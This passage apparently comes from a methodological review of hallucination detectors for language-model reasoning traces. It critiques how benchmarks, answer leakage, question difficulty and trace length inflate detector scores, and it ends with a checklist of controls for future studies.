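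On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, RACE had an AUROC of 24.28 under FORCE and 59.01 under REMOVE with traces from Gemma-3-27B. An AUROC of 50 is equivalent to guessing. With the right answer at the end of every trace, RACE tended to give correct traces higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. This is surprising because a wrong trace should now match its answer less well, and RACE is designed to detect that mismatch. Zollicoffer and colleagues interpret the change in AUROC as a sign that RACE responds strongly to how the answer appears, but they don't explain why the ranking reversed.

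Some of the other low scores are inevitable. A method that only compares final answers must score exactly 50 under FORCE, which makes all the answers to a question identical. The test is more informative about methods like RACE that are supposed to assess the reasoning.

### A detector made of word counts

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built their own detector, TRACT, which uses only the text of the ten traces, without the answer lines. Its eleven features include the number of question marks per step, the average number of words per step, the length of the longest trace, and whether hedging increases as a trace goes on. Others measure how many words the traces share at their midpoints and at their ends. If two steps contain 5 and 7 distinct words and share 4, they contain 8 distinct words in total, so their overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. TRACT puts the features on a common scale and adds them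 with fixed weights.

The table gives AUROCs on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.28 | 59.01 | 73.93 | 73.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.58 | 48.74 | 71.89 | 72.91 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 48.38 | 45.85 | 63.66 | 63.70 |
| Nemotron-30B | 60.92 | 50.68 | 74.26 | 78.98 |
| Nova Pro | 48.00 | 56.30 | 56.75 | 56.75 |

TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark under FORCE, and in 14 under REMOVE. But on a task about tracking swapped objects, it scored 44.59 for Nova Pro, slightly worse than the 50 expected from guessing.

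TRACT's scores are steady mostly because it discards the answer lines before computing anything. The high scores are more informative than their steadiness, although the comparison would favour TRACT if its designers chose the features and their signs after looking at these benchmarks.

Passing both tests doesn't show that a detector evaluates reasoning, because a detector that counts words and hedges can pass them without checking whether an argument is valid. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient. The answer can also remain in a trace after REMOVE. In the train example, line 2 still ends in 40, and if ten traces ended in different numbers, TRACT's measure of shared words would reflect the disagreement. The group of features that includes this measure reached 80.3 on its own on a set of mathematics problems.

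Agreement between answers is still a useful clue if the only goal is to catch wrong answers. On unedited traces, adding a simple count of repeated answers to TRACT raised its average AUROC by about 3 to 20 points, depending on the model. The clue becomes a problem when researchers credit the result to the reasoning, or when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

### The same test for hidden states

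All eight detectors work from text alone, so the results point to a possible problem for hidden-state methods but don't show that those methods have it. Nobody has published FORCE and REMOVE results for the trajectory detectors covered here, though the test would take little compute.

For REMOVE, researchers would only have to drop the last vector and recompute the score, because deleting the last line doesn't change the earlier step vectors. For FORCE, they would have to run a short forward pass over the new last line. With detectors that process a trace in both directions, like GeoReason's student, they would also have to rescore the earlier steps.

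FORCE needs an extra control. In the train example, it puts "60 km/h" right after "v = 40", a contradiction that a correct trace doesn't contain. A drift detector might do well just by detecting a jump that this edit created. Researchers could therefore also put the same wrong answer, say 50 km/h, at the end of every trace. Right and wrong traces would then both end in a contradiction, so a detector would need some other difference to separate them.

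REMOVE would be stricter if it cut each trace just before the final result first appears. In the example, this would also remove the end of line 2. Comparing traces after the same number of tokens would then prevent the position of the cut from revealing the length.

### False answers written for a benchmark

Some benchmarks supply both the right and the wrong answers, and the model under study only reads them. If another model wrote the false answers, they may differ in style from the true ones. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examine how much this difference inflates results. They compare 22 detectors on six datasets. Four of these (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) supply the answers. The paper describes the answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used Llama-3.3-70B as the main model and checked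 the leading methods on eleven others with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

The paper's detector, a probe on differences between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. This casts doubt on other high scores from HaluEval, including the 0.98 in *Hallucination Basins* and the 0.93 for the sparse-autoencoder probe of Chen and colleagues. Differences in style may not explain the whole drop, since a model's own errors could also be harder to recognise than planted ones.

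Hussain and Kantarcioglu also use a control that measures word overlap without access to the model's internals. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, which they take as proof that surface wording reveals the label. But their formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, so it gives each pair a single score, which can't distinguish the two answers. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference, the control is given the correct answer, and its high score is little evidence that surface wording alone reveals the label. A classifier that reads each answer without the reference would be a better control.

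The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer differences | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Hidden states from the same layers | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Word-overlap control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The probes do well on HaluBench, though the control's score of 0.77 suggests that the text there also contains an easier clue. On RAGTruth, they do no better than guessing. The paper states that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The test set had only about 100 texts. At that size, a detector that guesses at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples, so a weak signal could easily go unnoticed.

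Other figures in the paper conflict, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single number. For example, the layer-difference probe's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a verification table and 0.64 in a test of transfer between datasets.

### Removing the differences

For trajectory methods, the most useful experiment in *PARALLAX* is an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The full probe averages the hidden states over all tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the way up the model. It then takes the six differences between pairs of layers, adds the cosine similarity and distance for each pair, and passes everything to a linear classifier. The ablated version gives the classifier the hidden states themselves.

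Removing the differences between layers raised the average AUROC across the twelve models from 0.669 to 0.718 on TruthfulQA and from 0.879 to 0.883 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose for every model. The signal seems to be in the layers themselves, and the differences between them add nothing that this classifier can use.

Much of this follows from algebra. If a classifier gives the difference h₂ − h₁ a weight of 3, it computes 3h₂ − 3h₁, which it could also compute from the two states. A linear classifier that receives the states can therefore do anything it could do with the differences, but it can't compute the cosines and distances. The paper describes the ablation as using three layers rather than four, so the simpler version may have matched the full one with less input.

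Like the comparison by Damirchi and colleagues, this experiment concerns movement between layers and leaves drift between steps untested.

The way answers are labelled can give detectors another easy clue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that detectors score much lower when a language model judges whether answers are true than when researchers label them by word overlap with a reference answer. It also finds that answer length alone can detect hallucinations as well as complex detectors do. Overlap labels could easily link length to hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an overlap score of 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words don't match. A strict cut-off would label the longer answer a hallucination, so a detector could score well by measuring length.

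### What the question alone reveals

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much of a detector's score could come from the question. Its probe reads hidden states from one intermediate layer, by default only those of the question's tokens. It predicts whether the model's answer will be correct before the model generates one. Despite its name, the probe doesn't measure drift between steps. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the same name for a different method, their layer-difference probe.

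Bhatnagar and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. Across the twelve combinations, the probe's average AUROC was 0.81 with the question alone and 0.85 with the answer included, with gains ranging from 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available before the model began to answer. Both averages are probably slightly too high because they use the best layer for each combination.

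This is a problem for any trajectory score reported across different questions. A detector that reaches 0.80 on such a set could be using only information from the question, which later hidden states still carry. But most of these answers were short, and a long trace might add more information. On multiple-choice questions where the model reasons before answering, the probe's AUROC was 0.049 higher with the whole answer than with only the first 5%.

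A question can reveal that it is hard for most models, or that this particular model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate the two by using an outside model. They trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from question vectors produced by a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder has no access to Llama's internals and presumably knows few of the answers, but the classifier reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

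A detector may predict errors by recognising a question's subject or format. If Llama is good at science and weak at history, knowing the subject is enough to predict many of its errors. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to get right by chance.

When Seo and colleagues drew training and test questions from different subjects, the outside classifier's AUROC on the ParaRel dataset fell from 0.83 to 0.58, while the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The gap between them widened from 0.06 to 0.13, so the probe did use information specific to Llama, but much less than its original score suggested.

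*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that a model's hidden states for a question contain information that isn't specific to one dataset. Linear probes trained on trivia questions also predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would correctly answer other kinds of knowledge questions. These predictions are useful for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model.

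*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that the hidden states in a reasoning trace contain information that isn't visible in the text. A probe on the first step's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.787 for predicting whether the trace would succeed, about 98% of the AUROC from the full trace. A word-frequency classifier on the text of that step scored 0.197 lower, and the steps did not differ significantly in length.

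The comparison is good evidence that the detector isn't just reading the simplest wording clues, but it could still be relying on how difficult the question is. The first step's hidden state contains information about the question, whereas the text classifier saw only the step. A fairer comparison would also give the text classifier the question and add a probe on the question's last token. If that probe also scored about 0.79, the first step would have contributed nothing to the detector's score.

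### How much does length explain?

Trace length is a strong clue to whether an answer is right for some models and a weak one for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best group but 44.4% in the group with the longest traces. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84.4% of the time on its longest traces, a few points below its best group. Researchers therefore need a separate length baseline for each model they test.

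A simple rule based on length can also do about as well as a detector that tries to locate the error. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a hidden-state probe scored 0.463 on this task across 2,289 new cases, and a length rule scored 0.469. None of the probe's ten training runs beat the rule. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from −0.026 to +0.014, so at best the probe was slightly more accurate.

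Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting results for measures of a trajectory's shape with and without a correction for length, then checking that the corrected measures no longer depend on length. One correction may not be enough, because when they tried four kinds on programming problems, their results for directness kept the same overall pattern but varied in size.

### Reasoning can hide the usual cues

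Detectors that work on short answers may also lose some of their clues when a model reasons first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. On a set of science questions, the reasoning prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC for detecting its remaining errors from the probabilities of the answer options fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The model had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

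In one example, a model gave the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When prompted to reason step by step, it still answered incorrectly, but it attributed the answer to sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

The broader experiment covered eight detectors, and reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. About half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference. The AUROC fell in 53 of 96 settings for a score based on hidden states, and in 41 of 96 for one based on attention. These two counts give little support to Cheng and colleagues' description of methods that use internal states as especially vulnerable. The counts don't measure how large the drops were.

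Reasoning could cause part of the effect by correcting the mistakes that are easiest to detect. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to detect on average, even if their internal signals stayed the same. Comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning would help show how much of the effect this explains. The experiment did not test trained probes or drift between steps, so it is unclear whether trajectory detectors have the same problem.

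### Controls for a convincing study

A study that credits its results to the movement of hidden states would need to rule out these clues on the same data:

1. Sample several traces for each question and compute the AUROC within questions. A detector that uses only the question then scores 0.5.
2. Report simple baselines, including trace length, step number, hedging and a text classifier that sees both the question and the trace. A probe on the question's last token should be among them.
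3. Test the detector on unedited traces, under FORCE and REMOVE, and with the same wrong answer at the end of every trace.
4. Use answers that the model wrote itself, and have people or a validated judge label them for truth, not word overlap. Claims about locating errors need labels for individual steps.
5. Give the same classifier the step vectors with and without their differences, then shuffle the steps. If neither change matters, the movement isn't responsible for the result.
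6. Compare traces after equal numbers of tokens, and report trajectory measures before and after more than one correction for length.
7. Keep all labels of the test traces away from the detector, unlike GeoReason's teacher, which uses them for centring. Choose the layer, sign and threshold on separate questions, and include at least one subject that is absent from training.
8. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, not single traces.
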